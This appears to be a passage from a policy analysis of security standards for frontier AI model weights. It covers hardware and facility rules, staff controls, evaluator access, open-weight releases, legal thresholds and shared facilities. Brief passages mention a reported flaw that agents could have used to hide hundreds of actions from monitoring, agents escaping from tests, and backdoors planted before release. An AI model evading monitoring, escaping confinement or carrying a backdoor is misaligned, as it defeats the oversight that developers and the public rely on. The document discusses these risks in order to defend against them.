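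The standard calls for hardware accelerators that can deny the host computer access to their memory, encrypt data sent to other chips and resist physical tampering. Manufacturers have to design these features into a chip before production, so developers have to request them years ahead. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor's trusted execution environment for memory isolation.

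Buildings would have to meet the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms for handling secret information. The rules require soundproofing, shielding against radio signals and entrances with two interlocking doors. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Cabinets for the most sensitive computers must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

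At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in protected areas at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. A site that runs around the clock needs about ten such employees (2 × 8,760 hours a year, divided by roughly 1,800 working hours each), not counting anyone who does other work. Staff in the most sensitive jobs would go through new background checks every 13 months and accept restrictions on their work after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the strongest attackers, so developers may need the government's help.

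The controls would affect researchers' daily work. The whole research network would have no outside connection. Within it, the computers that hold the weights would sit in separate "weight enclaves", where nobody could write and run code interactively and every program would need testing and a digital signature before it ran. People who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, so the enclave rules could slow some safety research more than ordinary product work.

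The standard allows faster experiments outside the enclaves, where researchers and AI agents could run unreviewed code in confined machines. An office in San Francisco could connect to a distant data centre over encrypted links, which partly answers Steven Adler's objection that research teams would have to move to places such as Iowa. But the office would have to meet the same building rules, which ban mobile phones, wireless networks and video calls in the protected area.

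Training across several sites could be the hardest part. Each enclave has to stay in one building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. A training run that updates its weights every 15 seconds does so 5,760 times a day, so exchanging updates by drive once a day would require a very different method. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules.

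The text of the standard gives no estimate of the cost of compliance.

The clearest public figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal for a national programme. In it, Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report on model weights, estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would require "tens of billions" in funding. Under the proposal, the government would own the centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The figure covers shared facilities, so it is not an estimate of what one developer would pay to secure its existing sites.

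Nevo would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. A pilot site could also protect a model found after training to be dangerous. He argues that developing these tools would not itself slow AI progress, because companies need not use all of them immediately. He is right about the preparation, but most of the disruption described above would come when a developer activated SL5.

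The plan would also shift much of the cost from developers to taxpayers. Nevo justifies this with the same economic argument that supporters of a federal statute make. The government could recover some of the money by charging developers rent.

### Evaluators and internal critics

Strict access rules can exclude the people most likely to notice a problem. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outside access improved security in this case, and verifying the fixes would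 require more outside access.

Every extra person with access also adds risk. In the earlier calculation for a two-person rule, expanding a group of ten by six evaluators, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, would raise the annual chance that at least two members are compromised from 0.4% to 1.1%. But this assumes that evaluators can approve copies of the weights, which they rarely need to do. An evaluator who can run tests and read monitoring records through a controlled interface adds much less risk.

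Internal critics have a different problem, because they may not know what to ask for. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI failed to connect warning signs that different teams had seen, and dividing information into compartments could make such signs even harder to connect. Stricter monitoring might also deter employees from raising concerns, especially if the company could see who had opened which document.

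A developer could let a few internal reviewers read across compartments but not copy weights. Those reviewers would be valuable targets for spies, so they would need close protection. Confidentiality agreements should also state that current and former employees may report dangers to a regulator.

### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no reason to protect them from theft afterwards. It can argue that publication has security benefits, because outside researchers can study the model without asking permission and users can run it on their own computers without sending private data to a developer. Small companies that can't afford to train a model can also adapt an existing one. A rule that required developers to keep every capable model's weights secret would end these uses of capable models.

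The main reply is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. When OpenAI delayed a planned open model for more safety tests, Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. A company can fix a flaw in an online service for every user, but it cannot stop people from using old copies of a published model or removing its safeguards.

That reply is about whether a model is too dangerous to release, which is a separate question from how to guard it. A rule meant to prevent theft could ban some releases by accident, so a legislature that wants to ban them should say so explicitly. The EU code and California's SB 53 avoid this problem by applying their weight-security provisions to unreleased models.

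Before release, an open-weight developer needs most of the same controls as any other developer. Its agents can escape from a test, and a thief may want a version the company has decided not to publish. Sabotage could be worse than at a closed company, because everyone who downloads the model would also receive any backdoor in it. Publishing a hash of the finished weights would let users check that their copy is genuine, but it would not reveal a backdoor planted before the developer made the hash.

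### Smaller firms and the legal thresholds

Critics of regulation often argue that mandates entrench large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. Thresholds in current laws limit this effect, as four hypothetical companies illustrate.

| Company | Largest training run, in operations | Annual revenue | EU security duty | Security framework duty in California, New York and Illinois |
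|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | 10²⁴ | $5 million | Not presumed | No |
| Specialist developer | 5 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | Presumed | No |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | Presumed | No |
| Established developer | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | Presumed | Yes |

The claim is a weak objection to the three state laws, because their security-framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is a stronger objection to the EU's rule, which has no revenue threshold. If an adequate security programme cost $10 million a year (another invented figure), it would take 20% of the specialist developer's revenue but only 0.05% of the established developer's.

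Comparing the cost of security controls with revenue can overstate the burden on a start-up with rich investors. A company that can pay nearly $200 million for a training run on the scale of Gemini Ultra's can probably find another $10 million to protect the model.

Contracts may favour large companies more than statutes do. A small developer that wants a government customer must accept the same security terms as a large one, whatever its revenue. It also has less power to negotiate with a cloud host, and fewer staff to fill in forms and answer auditors. Small firms would find an SL5 mandate harder still, because few could afford a shielded building or persuade a chip manufacturer to change its designs.

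Exempting small firms creates a security risk, because attackers may prefer firms with weaker defences. Thresholds that exempt these firms protect competition partly by leaving some capable models less protected.

### Tiers, phase-in periods and shared facilities

Tiered requirements make developers pay for the strongest protection only where the danger justifies it. OpenAI did a version of this in August, when it reserved its strictest safeguards for Astra and for cyber-related work. Total computing use fell only slightly, which suggests that a tiered rule can leave most research running.

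The same figures show a weakness of tiers. Researchers moved computing power to models with lighter restrictions, so the lower tier has to be safe enough for the extra work. The July attack did not involve Astra, so a rule covering only Astra would not have applied to it.

Legislators also have to decide how to assign models to tiers. Computing power is easy to measure but becomes a worse guide over time. If better algorithms keep tripling effective computing power each year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Tests of a model's capabilities would track the danger more closely, but they would give developers a reason to test less thoroughly. A sensible rule could use computing power to decide which models need testing, then use the results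 to set the tier.

Phase-in periods help most when the delay matches the time a control actually takes to install. A possible schedule might look like this:

| Time after the law passes | Requirement | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | Monitor all dangerous tests and block unapproved internet access | OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and announced training without live internet access within about three months of discovering the July attack |
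| One year | Meet SL3 for the weights of the most capable models | RAND allows six to twelve months |
| Several years | Have SL5 chips and buildings ready, without necessarily using them | The Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029 |

A company with a deadline several years away may do nothing until the last year. Intermediate steps, such as proof that the developer has agreed on security features with a chip supplier, would reduce this risk. Weights also remain exposed to the strongest attackers in the meantime, and no deadline can prevent that if the hardware doesn't exist yet.

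A small firm with a dangerous model may never be able to afford SL5 alone. Shared facilities address this problem, while tiers and extra time do not. If a facility cost $30 billion, an invented figure within Nevo's range, and six developers split it equally, each would pay $5 billion, or ten years' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Charging each developer for the space it uses would be much more affordable for such a company, and a public subsidy could reduce the price further.

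But a shared site would put several companies' most valuable models in one place, making it a more attractive target. Developers would also worry that rivals could learn their methods and that the government, as landlord, could cut them off. Giving each developer a separate enclave and control of its own keys would help protect against theft by other tenants. The fear of political pressure is harder to remove, given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so the law should set out who qualifies for space and let a company challenge an eviction in court.
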